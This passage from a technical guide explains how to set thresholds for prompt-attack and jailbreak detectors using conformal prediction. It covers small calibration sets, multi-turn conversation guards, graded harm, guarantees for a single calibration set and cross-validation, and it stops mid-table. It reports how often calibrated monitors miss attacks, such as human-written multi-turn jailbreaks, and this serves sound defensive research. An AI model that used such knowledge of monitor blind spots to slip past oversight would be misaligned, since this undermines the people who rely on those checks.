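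A small calibration set adds false alarms, however good the detector is. Luo and colleagues prove that if a rule looks only at how a new score ranks among the n calibration scores, and guarantees a miss rate of ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. At a tolerance of 5%, this minimum is 45% with ten attacks but only 5% with 18. With 18 attacks, the developer can avoid the abrupt change in the table above by using the lowest score as the threshold and also raising an alarm on a random 5% of all inputs. The miss rate is then 95% of 1/19, or 5%. The drawback is that the same message may raise an alarm one day and not the next.

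Harmless inputs are usually plentiful, so the developer can measure the false alarm rate separately. If 20 of 1,000 fresh harmless messages raise an alarm, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 2.9% at 95% confidence. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when traffic is heavy. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 500 needless reviews a day.

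### Separate guarantees for separate groups

Calibrating on attacks alone is one half of class-conditional conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each class of input. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes this method as a type of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the user divides the data into groups and calibrates within each. Each threshold depends on only one group, so the share of attacks in real traffic does not affect the guarantee. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples from their data, which did not qualitatively change the results.

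A developer who wants to limit both misses and false alarms can set a second threshold using harmless messages. With 999 harmless messages and a false alarm limit of 1%, this threshold is the tenth-highest score. Suppose that score is 0.60, while the threshold from the attacks is 0.22. A message that scores between 0.22 and 0.60 could plausibly be harmless or an attack. Raising an alarm on all of these messages would break the limit on false alarms, and ignoring them would break the limit on misses, so the developer has to send them to a human reviewer or find a better detector.

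Splitting the attacks into groups leaves fewer for setting each group's threshold. If the developer wants a 5% guarantee for each of three groups of 20 attacks, each group's threshold must be its lowest score. With four groups of 15, no group has enough attacks for that guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by language models, sets a threshold for each role that a field can play in a call, and pools the high-risk roles that it cannot certify individually. The guarantee for a pooled group covers only the group's average, so one role may still have a high error rate.

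### When the detector gives only a few different scores

Bista and colleagues instead used 2,000 legitimate emails to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 1%, which left the detection rate without any guarantee. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each email was malicious, and the models returned only 11 and 10 different values, respectively. Many emails therefore had identical scores, and a threshold can't separate emails with the same score.

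GPT-4o's false alarm rate was 0.1%, well under the 1% limit, but it caught only 56% of malicious emails. The next lower threshold would have caught 89%, but with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, over the limit. For Claude, raising the limit from 1% to 5% changed nothing because no usable threshold lay between the two. A fine-tuned BERT model, a much smaller language model that produced 1,176 different scores, caught 99.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.6%.

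When the calibration set consists of attacks, ties cause extra false alarms instead. If the 12 lowest of 60 attacks all score 0.7, the threshold is 0.7, and every harmless message with that score raises an alarm. Breaking ties at random avoids this problem. It raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80%, but 17% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which is awkward for an analyst who has to explain a decision. Averaging several runs of the model also gives finer scores. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the detection rate from 29% to 73% with almost the same false alarm rate.

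### Conversations as units

Many attacks on chatbots unfold over several messages, each of which may look innocent. The messages in a conversation are not exchangeable, because the attacker adapts to the replies. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) therefore treats the whole conversation as one attack. If an evaluator picks attackers at random from a pool and asks each to do their best, the conversations are exchangeable, however the messages within each one depend on each other.

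The guard computes a suspicion score after every turn, using the conversation so far. When the score first reaches the threshold, the guard withholds that turn's reply and ends the conversation. It succeeds if it stops the conversation at or before the first unsafe reply. Calibrating the threshold therefore requires malicious conversations with the first unsafe reply labeled.

The problem then reduces to the earlier one, with each malicious conversation represented by its highest suspicion score at any turn up to and including the first unsafe reply. The guard stops the conversation in time exactly when this score is at or above the threshold. With 60 malicious conversations and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the third-lowest of the 60 scores. But a harmless conversation can trigger the guard at any turn, so longer ones have more chances to do so.

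Zhang and colleagues had one language model attack another, using 13 strategies, and also replayed attack prompts written by human red-teamers. In some tests they told the target to comply more readily, so that the guard had more to block. They found no violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, detector and setting. On one dataset they repeated the calibration with 15, 30, 45 and 60 malicious conversations instead of the full 416. The guarantee held each time, and the results with 60 were very close to those with 416. With 15, though, the lowest tolerance available is 1/16, or 6.3%, and the guard can meet a stricter one only by ending every conversation before the first reply.

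The false refusal rate, the share of harmless conversations that the guard ends, varied widely. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded against the more compliant targets when the threshold allowed a false refusal rate of 5%.

| Source of the attacks | Attacks that still succeed | Share of attacks the calibration promised to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 attacking GPT-5 | 3.4% | 97.0% |
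| Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| Human-written prompts | 47.2% | 44.5% |

On the human-written prompts, a developer who can tolerate only 5% false refusals gets a valid guarantee that the guard will stop fewer than half of all attacks. Even with 15% false refusals, 19% of the attacks succeeded. These figures come from only 89 malicious test conversations, so the 47.2% is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. They are still more relevant to deployment than the figures from the other two tests, because the harmless conversations in this test came from real users rather than a model.

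A better score gives the same guarantee with fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues combined an existing safety classifier with a measure of how far each reply lies from known harmless replies. On the human-written prompts, with 5% false refusals, 47.2% of attacks succeeded against the combined score, compared with 62.9% against the classifier alone.

They also show how to combine two separately calibrated detectors. If the guard stops a conversation as soon as either detector raises an alarm, each can use the full 5% tolerance, because an attack has to get past both. If the guard waits until both do, an attack needs to get past only one, so each detector gets half the tolerance. At 2.5%, the smallest useful calibration set rises from 19 attacks to 39, and with 60 attacks each threshold drops from the third-lowest score to the lowest.

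### Graded harm

Counting misses treats a missed insult like a missed set of instructions for making a weapon. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of different sizes. Let Lᵢ(t) be the harm from attack i when the threshold is t, and let B be the greatest harm that any attack can do. The developer chooses the highest threshold t for which

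(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected harm from the next attack is then at most ε, which is now a tolerance for average harm. The extra B in the sum allows for the most harm the next attack could do. If every miss counts as 1 and every alarm as 0, the formula again gives the k-th lowest score.

Take 39 attacks, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05. The total harm from missed attacks, plus 1, may not exceed 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the developer can accept a total of 1. The four attacks with the lowest scores are:

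| Score | Harm if missed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.31 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The detector can miss the first three attacks but not the fourth, so the threshold is 0.31. If every miss counted as 1, the threshold would be 0.18, and more harmless messages would raise an alarm. Using 0.31 avoids those extra alarms, but the developer gives up the limit on the number of misses. At that threshold, the detector misses three of the 39 attacks, or 7.7%.

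The proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases the harm from any attack. If the developer already knew how much harm the next attack would do at each threshold, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average harm over all n + 1 attacks is at most ε. By exchangeability, the next attack is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected harm at that threshold is at most ε. The developer doesn't know the next attack's harm and uses the upper bound B instead, which gives an equal or lower threshold. If lowering the threshold never increases harm, the expected harm is still at most ε.

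This condition can fail when an alarm passes the message to a backup model that handles some attacks worse than the original, because lowering the threshold then increases the harm from those attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the expected harm can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the tolerance. They restore the guarantee by replacing each attack's loss at a threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any lower one, but this can make the threshold very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that one more data point hardly changes the result, and that the condition on losses is one way to ensure it.

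The harm must also have a known maximum, B, and a higher maximum requires more test attacks. If the worst attack could cost $1 million and the developer will accept an average of $5,000 per attack, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds that limit when n, the number of test attacks, is below 199.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a graded loss to decide when a language model should defer to a more cautious one. The first model scores the possible answers, and the system lists those within a set margin of the best score. If only one answer is listed, the system uses it. Otherwise, the cautious model picks from the list. The loss is the gap between the cautious model's highest rating for any possible answer and its highest rating for a listed one, so widening the margin never increases the loss. The guarantee covers harm only as the cautious model rates it, so any danger that model overlooks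 adds nothing to the loss.

The set of actions the developer averages over matters as much as the loss. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply risk control to agents that operate a phone, counting a loss whenever the agent carries out a harmful action. They calibrate on all proposed actions, including harmless ones, and say that a setting of 1% keeps harmful actions to at most 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. But the formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 500, including ten harmful ones, the harmful actions are 1% of those proposed but 2% of those carried out. If only five in 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, the agent can carry out all five and stay within the limit. Calibrating only on attacks prevents this, because harmless actions cannot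 dilute the average.

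## What the guarantee promises about the one calibration set in hand

With 19 attacks, a developer can limit a detector's average miss rate to 5%, but limiting one particular system's failure rate to 5% takes 59 tests with no failures. A developer who calibrates once and deploys the result also has one particular threshold, at which the detector has a true miss rate M. M varies between calibration sets because a set with too few unsuspicious-looking attacks produces a threshold that is too high. The average guarantee limits the mean of M over all possible calibration sets to ε. The guarantee for the set in hand limits M to ε in all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

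### How far the true miss rate can stray

Suppose the attacks are drawn independently from one population and no two scores are equal. Let G(t) be the share of the population that scores below t. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n calibration scores, M is the value of G at that threshold.

For any one calibration attack, G gives the share of the population that looks less suspicious. This share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because an attack has a 5% chance of being among the least suspicious 5%, a 30% chance of being among the least suspicious 30%, and so on. G also preserves the order of the scores, so M has the same distribution as the k-th lowest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, however good or bad the detector is. This is a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, and its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the ranking argument.

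M exceeds ε when fewer than k of the calibration attacks come from the least suspicious share ε of the population. The number that do is binomial, so

P(M > ε) = Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1.

With 39 attacks and a tolerance of 5%, the conformal rule picks the second-lowest score, and the mean of M is 2/40, or 5%. M exceeds 5% if at most one of the 39 attacks comes from the least suspicious 5% of the population. The probability is 13.5% for none and 27.8% for exactly one, so the developer has a 41% chance of deploying a threshold that misses more than 5% of attacks. In one calibration set out of 20, M is above 11.6%.

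| Attacks | Threshold under the average guarantee | Chance that M exceeds 5% | Level that M exceeds in one set out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest score | 38% | 14.6% |
| 39 | second-lowest | 41% | 11.6% |
| 60 | third-lowest | 42% | 10.1% |
| 99 | fifth-lowest | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th-lowest | 48% | 6.2% |

Adding attacks to the calibration set makes M less likely to exceed the tolerance by a large amount, but it doesn't make M exceed the tolerance less often. The rule is designed to put the mean of M at the tolerance, so with a large calibration set M is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it.

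Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when scores can tie, the beta distribution still gives a safe upper limit on the chance of a high miss rate. They also give a simpler upper limit, exp(−2nΔ²), on the chance that M exceeds ε by Δ or more, but it is too loose for small sets. With 39 attacks, the simpler limit on the chance that M exceeds 11.6% is 71%, while the exact chance is 5%.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), which studies how to bound the states a controlled system can reach, repeated a calibration 1,000 times in simulation, with 100 fresh trajectories each time. The ordinary conformal threshold fell short of its target in 44.2% of the repeats, close to the 43.6% that the formula above gives.

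Future misses are also correlated because all future attacks face the same threshold. Under the 39-attack rule, the chance that two independent future attacks both get through is (2 × 3)/(40 × 41), or 0.37%. That chance would be 0.25% if every threshold had a miss rate of exactly 5%. One miss suggests that the threshold may be too high, so another miss becomes more likely.

### A threshold for the set in hand

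To get the stronger guarantee, the developer lowers the threshold to the kth lowest score, using the largest k for which P(M > ε) is at most δ. For the lowest score, k = 1, this probability is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a tolerance of ε = 5%, it first drops below 5% at n = 59, so a developer who sets the threshold at the lowest of 59 attack scores can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%.

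This is the same equation that produced the 59 clean tests, so the guarantee for the set in hand requires 59 attacks whether the developer is setting a threshold or testing a finished system. Using the second-lowest score as the threshold requires 93 attacks, and using the third-lowest requires 124, the same numbers as for tests that allow one or two failures.

The link holds for any rank. A threshold at the k-th lowest score misses k − 1 of the calibration attacks, and the exact binomial bound for k − 1 failures in n tests is a valid upper bound on M. This follows from the beta distribution and holds even though the same attacks set the threshold, provided the developer fixes k in advance. The developer therefore doesn't need to split the attacks. Setting the threshold with 30 attacks and testing it on the other 30 would give a bound of 9.5% even if the test had no misses. The table shows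 the bounds from using all 60.

| Threshold with 60 attacks | Average miss rate | Chance that M exceeds 5% | 95% upper bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1.6% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Second-lowest | 3.3% | 19% | 7.7% |
| Third-lowest | 4.9% | 42% | 10.1% |

The lower threshold causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, where the lowest scores were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22, the threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.08, so every harmless message that scores between those values now raises an alarm.

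*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes this correction for engineering models, such as those that predict stresses in an aircraft. Engineers often want a separate guarantee for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have few data points. The paper's main example has 100 calibration points and a target error rate of 10%. About 46% of ordinary conformal predictors exceed that rate, and about 10% have an error rate above 14%. The corrected method takes a worst acceptable error rate and a confidence level from the user, and uses the beta distribution to find the rank that meets both.

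The paper's equation for finding the rank has an error that would carry over into any code based on it. It sets the chance of falling short to 1 − δ instead of δ. With 60 attacks, a tolerance of 5% and δ = 5%, the printed equation selects the sixth-lowest score, at which M exceeds 5% in 92% of calibration sets. A related formula in the appendix has the correct δ.

With too few calibration points, no rank can deliver the requested error rate and confidence, although the paper presents its guarantee as informative whatever the size of the calibration set. An error rate of 5% at 95% confidence requires at least 59 points, and 10% requires at least 29. Below the minimum, the developer has to accept either a higher error rate or a lower confidence. A developer with 39 attacks who uses the lowest score can claim a miss rate of at most 7.4% with 95% confidence, or at most 5% with 86% confidence.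 The appendix also shows how to compute the bound for a predictor already calibrated in the ordinary way, which is useful to anyone judging a vendor's detector. If the vendor reports "a conformal guarantee of 5% from 39 attacks", the 95% bound on the detector's miss rate is 11.6%.

The correction is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941, Samuel Wilks worked out which ranked observation to use as a limit on a stated share of a population. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives his formula in a form that matches the rule above term by term. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction provides this kind of guarantee without modification. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, inverts the same beta distribution under the name Small-Sample Beta Correction.

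Nuclear engineers have used Wilks' formula since the early 1990s, when the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). To show with 95% confidence that a quantity such as a peak temperature stays below some level in 95% of cases, an analyst runs a simulation 59 times and takes the highest result as that level.

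Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object to the practice on the grounds that an analyst who repeats the procedure has a considerable chance of getting a higher limit. A detector's threshold also varies when the procedure is repeated. If two teams each draw 59 attacks from the same population, each is equally likely to end up with the lower threshold. When the threshold is the lowest of the 59 scores, the true miss rate is below 0.1% in about one set in 20 and above 4.9% in about one set in 20. Both extremes are consistent with the guarantee, but the team with the very low threshold may have far more false alarms. More attacks reduce this variation. With 999 attacks, the rule picks the 39th-lowest score, close to the 50th-lowest that the average guarantee allows.

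### Which guarantee a safety claim needs

Luo and colleagues, who tuned warning systems for drivers and robots, make the best case for the average guarantee. Most drivers will face at most one imminent collision in their lives, so they care about the chance that the warning fails that one time, which the average guarantee limits to 5%. It doesn't matter to them whether failures cluster in other cars. Luo and colleagues concede that a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, since many warnings could fail together. They found little correlation between failures in two sets of driving data, and suggest insurance against the remaining risk.

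They also argue that the average guarantee needs a weaker assumption. Each future case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, but future cases may depend on one another, as successive moments of one drive do. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the beta distribution also allows future cases to depend on one another. The distribution does require the calibration cases to be independent of one another, and each future case to come from the same population independently of the calibration set. In the driving example, where each calibration case comes from a different scene, the developer could have had the guarantee for the set in hand as well.

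The assumption matters when the calibration attacks are exchangeable but not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the distribution of scores in the set may then not converge to that of the population, so the beta distribution no longer applies. The average guarantee still holds, but it gives a weaker limit on how often M is large. If the mean of M is at most k/(n + 1), then by Markov's inequality M can exceed ε in at most a share k/((n + 1)ε) of calibration sets. With 59 attacks, the lowest score as the threshold and ε = 0.05, that limit is 33%, compared with 5% for independent attacks. Lowering it to 5% would take 399 attacks.

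In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on the average miss rate. They built a toy problem in which a robot fails when the sum of what it observes and an unseen disturbance crosses a limit. They used conformal prediction to produce many failure predictors, each from a fresh training set and with a guaranteed miss rate of 5%. The average miss rate met the guarantee, but many individual predictors missed more than 5% of failures. They point out that a designer with only one training set has no assurance about the predictor it produces.

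Their own method gives that assurance, but it needs far more data. For a drone that avoids obstacles, they used 10,000 simulated environments to prepare a neural network and another 10,000 to train it and prove a bound of 12.8% on its total error rate, which was actually about 10%. If a detector is finished except for its threshold, choosing a lower rank is enough to reduce the share of bad conformal predictors, so their description of this as "non-trivial" is too pessimistic for that case. Their problem is harder because their method trains the whole predictor on the data that support the bound.

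Farid and colleagues have the better argument when a developer calibrates once and uses the same threshold to protect every conversation. The users of such a system resemble Luo's fleet more than the single driver, because they all depend on one draw of the calibration set, and a bad draw does not average out as traffic grows. The average guarantee fits better when bad draws do average out, for example if the developer recalibrates every month on newly collected attacks, or if a regulator is concerned with the overall miss rate of many separately calibrated detectors.

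### Certifying a system from pass-or-fail results

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticize several control-engineering papers that scored each run of a system as safe or unsafe and then used the guarantee for the calibration set in hand to certify the system's failure rate. They argue that the certificates are invalid and that engineers should use binomial intervals such as Clopper and Pearson's.

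The smallest example has two calibration runs. If at least one of them was safe, the conformal procedure predicts that the next run will be safe. If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but gives the user no information. These uninformative predictions count as successes under the guarantee, and they are the only successes when the true failure rate is above the tolerance. A prediction of "safe" therefore does not prove that the failure rate is low.

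The advice to use binomial intervals is sound, but the example doesn't show that the conformal theorem is useless for certification. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most ε only when the procedure predicts "safe". If the true rate is above ε, every such claim is false, but the theorem guarantees that at most a share δ of calibration sets lead to one. The binomial test works the same way. The developer makes a false claim whenever a system with a failure rate above ε passes, and the test only makes such passes rare.

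The two methods are identical for a detector that outputs only 0 or 1. The lowest of 59 scores is 1 if the detector flags every attack. Otherwise it is 0, and the detector has to raise an alarm on everything. Clopper and Pearson's bound is more useful because it gives a figure for any number of failures, while a fixed pass mark gives none when the system fails too often. Coppola and Mazo also identify a clear error in one of the papers, which let the tolerance and the rank depend on the calibration results, although the theorem requires the user to choose both beforehand.

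### Checking the threshold against later attacks

After deployment, the developer may collect fresh attacks and count the misses. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this count follows a beta-binomial distribution, which reflects chance variation in both the calibration set and the new attacks. With a threshold from 39 attacks, the chance of ten or more misses among the next 100 is 13%, compared with 3% if the true miss rate were exactly 5%. Ten misses are therefore good evidence that this particular threshold is too high, but they don't show that the conformal method's assumptions were violated. *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* reports a similar pattern on real data, where the share of errors in a batch can exceed the target in most random splits even though its average stays under control.

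Zwart recommends planning for such a check from the start. The developer freezes the threshold, then uses a separate set of labelled cases, which Zwart calls an audit split, to measure the rates that the calibration leaves open, such as how often the system defers to a person. Because the threshold is fixed, the developer can compute an exact binomial interval for each rate. The developer has to name the rates in advance, and the intervals are not valid for a threshold chosen by comparing several on the audit data. For a detector, most of the audit split can be harmless messages, which leaves the scarce attacks available for setting the threshold.

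## Using the same attacks to train and to calibrate

If the developer has to build the detector from the same 60 attacks, each attack used for training can't be used to set the threshold. At a tolerance of 5%, split conformal prediction needs at least 19 attacks for the threshold, which leaves at most 41 for training. Cross-validation lets the developer use every attack for both purposes. The developer splits the attacks into K equal parts, called folds. For each fold, they train a detector on all the other folds and use it to score the attacks in that fold. Every attack then gets a score from a detector that did not train on it, and every detector trains on most of the attacks.

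Cross-validation helps only when the developer fits something to the attacks. If the monitor is an existing language model with a prompt written beforehand, the developer can use all 60 attacks to set the threshold. Cross-validation also doesn't help bound the failure rate of a fixed system, because splitting 60 verdicts into folds and averaging them gives the same share of failures as averaging all 60 at once. A developer may also be able to train on public attacks and keep all 60 of their own for calibration, but this leads to more false alarms if the public attacks are very different from their own.

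### What a cross-validation estimate measures

Suppose the developer uses ten folds of six attacks and a threshold fixed in advance. Each of the ten detectors trains on 54 attacks, and together they miss three of the 60 held-out attacks. The resulting 5% is an estimate of the average miss rate of detectors trained on 54 attacks. The developer will probably deploy a different detector, trained on all 60, whose miss rate may be higher or lower.

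It is tempting to treat the 60 results as independent tests and calculate a binomial bound. But any two of the ten training sets have 48 of their 54 attacks in common, so one misleading attack can cause misses in nine folds at once. Attacks in the same fold also face the same detector. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, ω the covariance of two results in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two results in different folds. With n results in folds of m, the variance of the estimated miss rate is

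[σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n.

The usual interval accounts only for σ², so it is too narrow when results are positively correlated. With 60 results and a correlation of just 0.02 between every pair, the true standard error is 48% larger than the usual formula gives.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of this variance from a single cross-validation is unbiased under every distribution. The expected product of two results is their covariance plus the square of the average miss rate. Any combination of these products that weights σ², ω and γ correctly leaves that square in the estimate's expected value.

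Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed nested cross-validation as a practical remedy. The developer runs a second cross-validation inside each training portion and compares its estimate with the result on the held-out fold. The developer repeats this many times to learn how much such estimates tend to differ from the true error rate. In many of their examples, the corrected intervals contained the true error rate about as often as intended, but the method has no finite-sample proof. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) reviews central limit theorems that justify approximate intervals when training is stable, meaning that changing one data point hardly changes the result. Those theorems also apply only to large samples.

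The conformal versions of cross-validation avoid the problem because they bound the chance of missing the next attack rather than estimate the miss rate.

### Why a leave-one-out threshold has no guarantee

The simplest approach is to make each attack its own fold. The developer trains 60 detectors, leaving out a different attack each time, and scores each attack with the detector that was not trained on it. The third-lowest score becomes the threshold. The developer then trains a final detector on all 60 attacks and deploys it with that threshold. Statisticians call this leave-one-out procedure the jackknife.

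This method's weakness is that it sets the threshold using detectors trained on 59 attacks but applies it to one trained on 60. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived algorithm whose output depends only on whether the number of training points is odd or even. Suppose a detector gives every input a score of 1 after training on 59 attacks and 0 after training on 60. The threshold is then 1, and the deployed detector misses every attack.

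The jackknife can also fail with ordinary algorithms. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reports that it performs extremely poorly with least-squares regression when the number of data points is close to the number of input variables. Removing one point can then change the fitted model a great deal.

Stability restores a guarantee, but a weak one for small samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a model that predicts a number and gives an interval around it. Suppose that removing one of the n data points changes the prediction by more than a small margin with probability at most η. If the developer widens the jackknife interval by that margin, the widened interval misses the true value with probability at most ε + 2√η + 1/(n + 1). For nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the outcome of the most similar data point, η is 1/n. With 60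 points and ε = 5%, the upper limit on the probability of a miss is 32%.

### Comparing scores from the same detector

Barber and colleagues' jackknife+ fixes the jackknife by dropping the final model. It also produces an interval for a number, such as the cost of an incident. For each data point i, the model trained without i predicts the new case, giving μ₋ᵢ(x), and makes an error of size Rᵢ on point i. The interval runs from the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋-th lowest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th lowest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. With 60 points and ε = 5%, these are the third-lowest and the 58th-lowest values. The absurd algorithm does not break this method, because each prediction and its error come from the same model. A version called CV+ uses K folds, so it needs only K models.

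Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, had already proposed the version for scores that detectors need. The developer compares the new input's score with that of each of the 60 attacks, using the detector trained without that attack. At a setting of 5%, the system raises an alarm if the input scores at least as high as three or more of the attacks. This is the split conformal rule, except that the comparisons use different detectors.

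For both the jackknife+ and the leave-one-out version of Vovk's method, the proved limit on the error rate is 2ε, so setting ε to 5% guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10%.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the factor by treating the comparisons as a tournament among 61 attacks, the original 60 and the next one. Each pair is scored by a hypothetical detector trained on the other 59, and the attack with the lower score loses. The system misses the next attack only if that attack loses at least 58 of its 60 comparisons. Because the attacks are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 61, so its chance of getting through depends on how many of them can lose at least 58 comparisons.

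If one detector made every comparison, the scores would form a single ranking, and only the three lowest attacks could lose at least 58 times. With a different detector for each pair, attack A can lose to B, B to C, and C to A. Five attacks can then lose 58 comparisons each. This happens if the five are arranged in a circle and each loses to the next two and to all 56 attacks outside the circle.

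Six attacks cannot each lose at least 58 of their 60 comparisons. There are 15 comparisons among the six, and at least one attack avoids losing in each. But an attack that loses at least 58 times can avoid losing at most twice, so the six could avoid losing at most 12 times in total. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5/61, or 8.2%, compared with 3/61 for a single detector. If the rule requires the input to match or beat at least k attacks, the limit is (2k − 1)/(n + 1). With k = 2 the limit is 3/61, so a developer who needs a proven miss rate of at most 5% can raise an alarm whenever an input matches or beats at least two of the 60 attacks.

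Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that shows the factor is unavoidable in general. At a setting of 5%, their formula guarantees an error rate above 5% only with more than about 170,000 data points, though they note that its constant is larger than necessary. In practice they usually see error rates close to the setting. Vovk found the same across eight random splits of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate, with 3,600 emails for training and either five or ten folds. The method's average confidence also varied only about half as much between splits as with a separate calibration set. A developer can reasonably expect a miss rate near 5% from the three-attack rule, but 60 attacks are far fewer than 3,600 emails, and the proof guarantees only that the rate is at most 8.2%.

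Vovk also tested computing a conformal p-value from each fold and combining them with Fisher's method, which assumes that the p-values are independent. The error rates were badly wrong because the p-values depend heavily on one another.

Using fewer folds saves training runs but weakens the proof. For K equal folds, Angelopoulos and colleagues limit the error rate to

2ε + 2(1 − ε) × min{(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), (1 − K/n)/(K + 1)}.

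With 60 attacks and ε = 5%, this limit is 22% for five folds, 24% for ten, 16% for 20 and 10% for 60. For 60 folds, the exact count above gives 8.2%. Five and ten folds, though common for estimating a model's error, are poor choices for a proved bound on so few attacks.

### A rule with the full guarantee

Barber and colleagues also propose a more cautious method, the jackknife-minmax, whose guarantee has no factor of two. Its interval runs from below the lowest of the n predictions to above the highest, with a margin taken from the leave-one-out errors. For a detector, the developer sets the threshold at the third-lowest leave-one-out score and raises an alarm if any of the 60 detectors scores the input at or above it.

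The proof turns the tournament back into a single ranking by giving each of the 61 attacks the highest score it receives from any detector trained without it. If the system misses the next attack, that attack's highest score is below at least 58 of the other attacks' leave-one-out scores, and so below at least 58 of their highest scores. It must therefore rank among the lowest three, which has probability 3/61, or 4.9%.

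The table shows how the two rules treat one new message. It lists the four attacks with the lowest leave-one-out scores, and the message scores below all the other attacks.

| Attack left out | Attack's score | Message's score from the same detector | Message scores at least as high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.24 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.27 | yes |
| C | 0.31 | 0.26 | no |
| D | 0.40 | 0.25 | no |

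The message scores at least as high as two of the attacks, so the two-attack rule raises an alarm. If its highest score from any of the 60 detectors is 0.27, the minmax rule raises no alarm, because the threshold is 0.31. Each rule's average miss rate has a proved upper bound of 4.9%.

Barber and colleagues consider the minmax method too conservative in general, because at the same setting its interval always contains the jackknife+ interval. But a developer who needs a proved 5% has to use the jackknife+ or Vovk's method at a stricter setting, which removes much of their advantage. If leaving out one attack hardly changes the scores, the minmax rule acts like a threshold at the third-lowest score and the two-attack rule like one at the second-lowest, so the minmax rule raises fewer false alarms. If the detectors disagree widely, the highest of 60 scores will often be high even for a harmless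 message, and the two-attack rule is likely to do better. The developer should choose between the two rules before seeing the attacks' scores.

The minmax rule also works better if all the detectors use the same scale. One way to do this is to replace each raw score with the share of a fixed set of harmless messages that score lower on the same detector. A score of 0.98 then means that the detector scored the input as more suspicious than 98% of those messages.

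Both rules require the developer to keep all 60 detectors and run them on every message. This takes little compute if each detector is a small classifier using features that a larger model has already computed, but it is impractical if each is a separately fine-tuned language model. If the developer replaces the 60 detectors with one trained on all the data, the procedure becomes the jackknife again and loses its guarantee.

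### Cross-validation with graded harm

Cohen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control*, extend the minmax method to K folds and to losses of different sizes. Applied to a detector, their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the attacks into K equal folds and train a detector without each fold.
2. For each possible threshold t, compute the average harm rₖ(t) in fold k from attacks that the fold's own detector would miss.
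3. Choose the highest t for which (r₁(t) + … + r_K(t) + B)/(K + 1) ≤ ε, where B is the greatest harm an attack can do.
4. In use, raise an alarm if any of the K detectors scores the input at or above t.

The theorem limits the expected harm from the next attack to ε. It requires that lowering the threshold never increases the harm from any attack, and that K ≥ B/(ε − b) − 1, where K is the number of folds and b and B are the least and greatest possible harm. For harms between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 5%, K must be at least 19. With fewer folds, B/(K + 1) alone is above 5%, so no threshold qualifies even if the detectors catch every attack. With ten folds, the tolerance cannot be below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

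The number of folds also affects the threshold, because the formula adds an imaginary extra fold in which every attack does the greatest possible harm. The table shows the effect for 60 attacks at a 5% tolerance, where every miss counts as 1.

| Folds | Attacks each detector trains on | Misses allowed among the 60 | Threshold |
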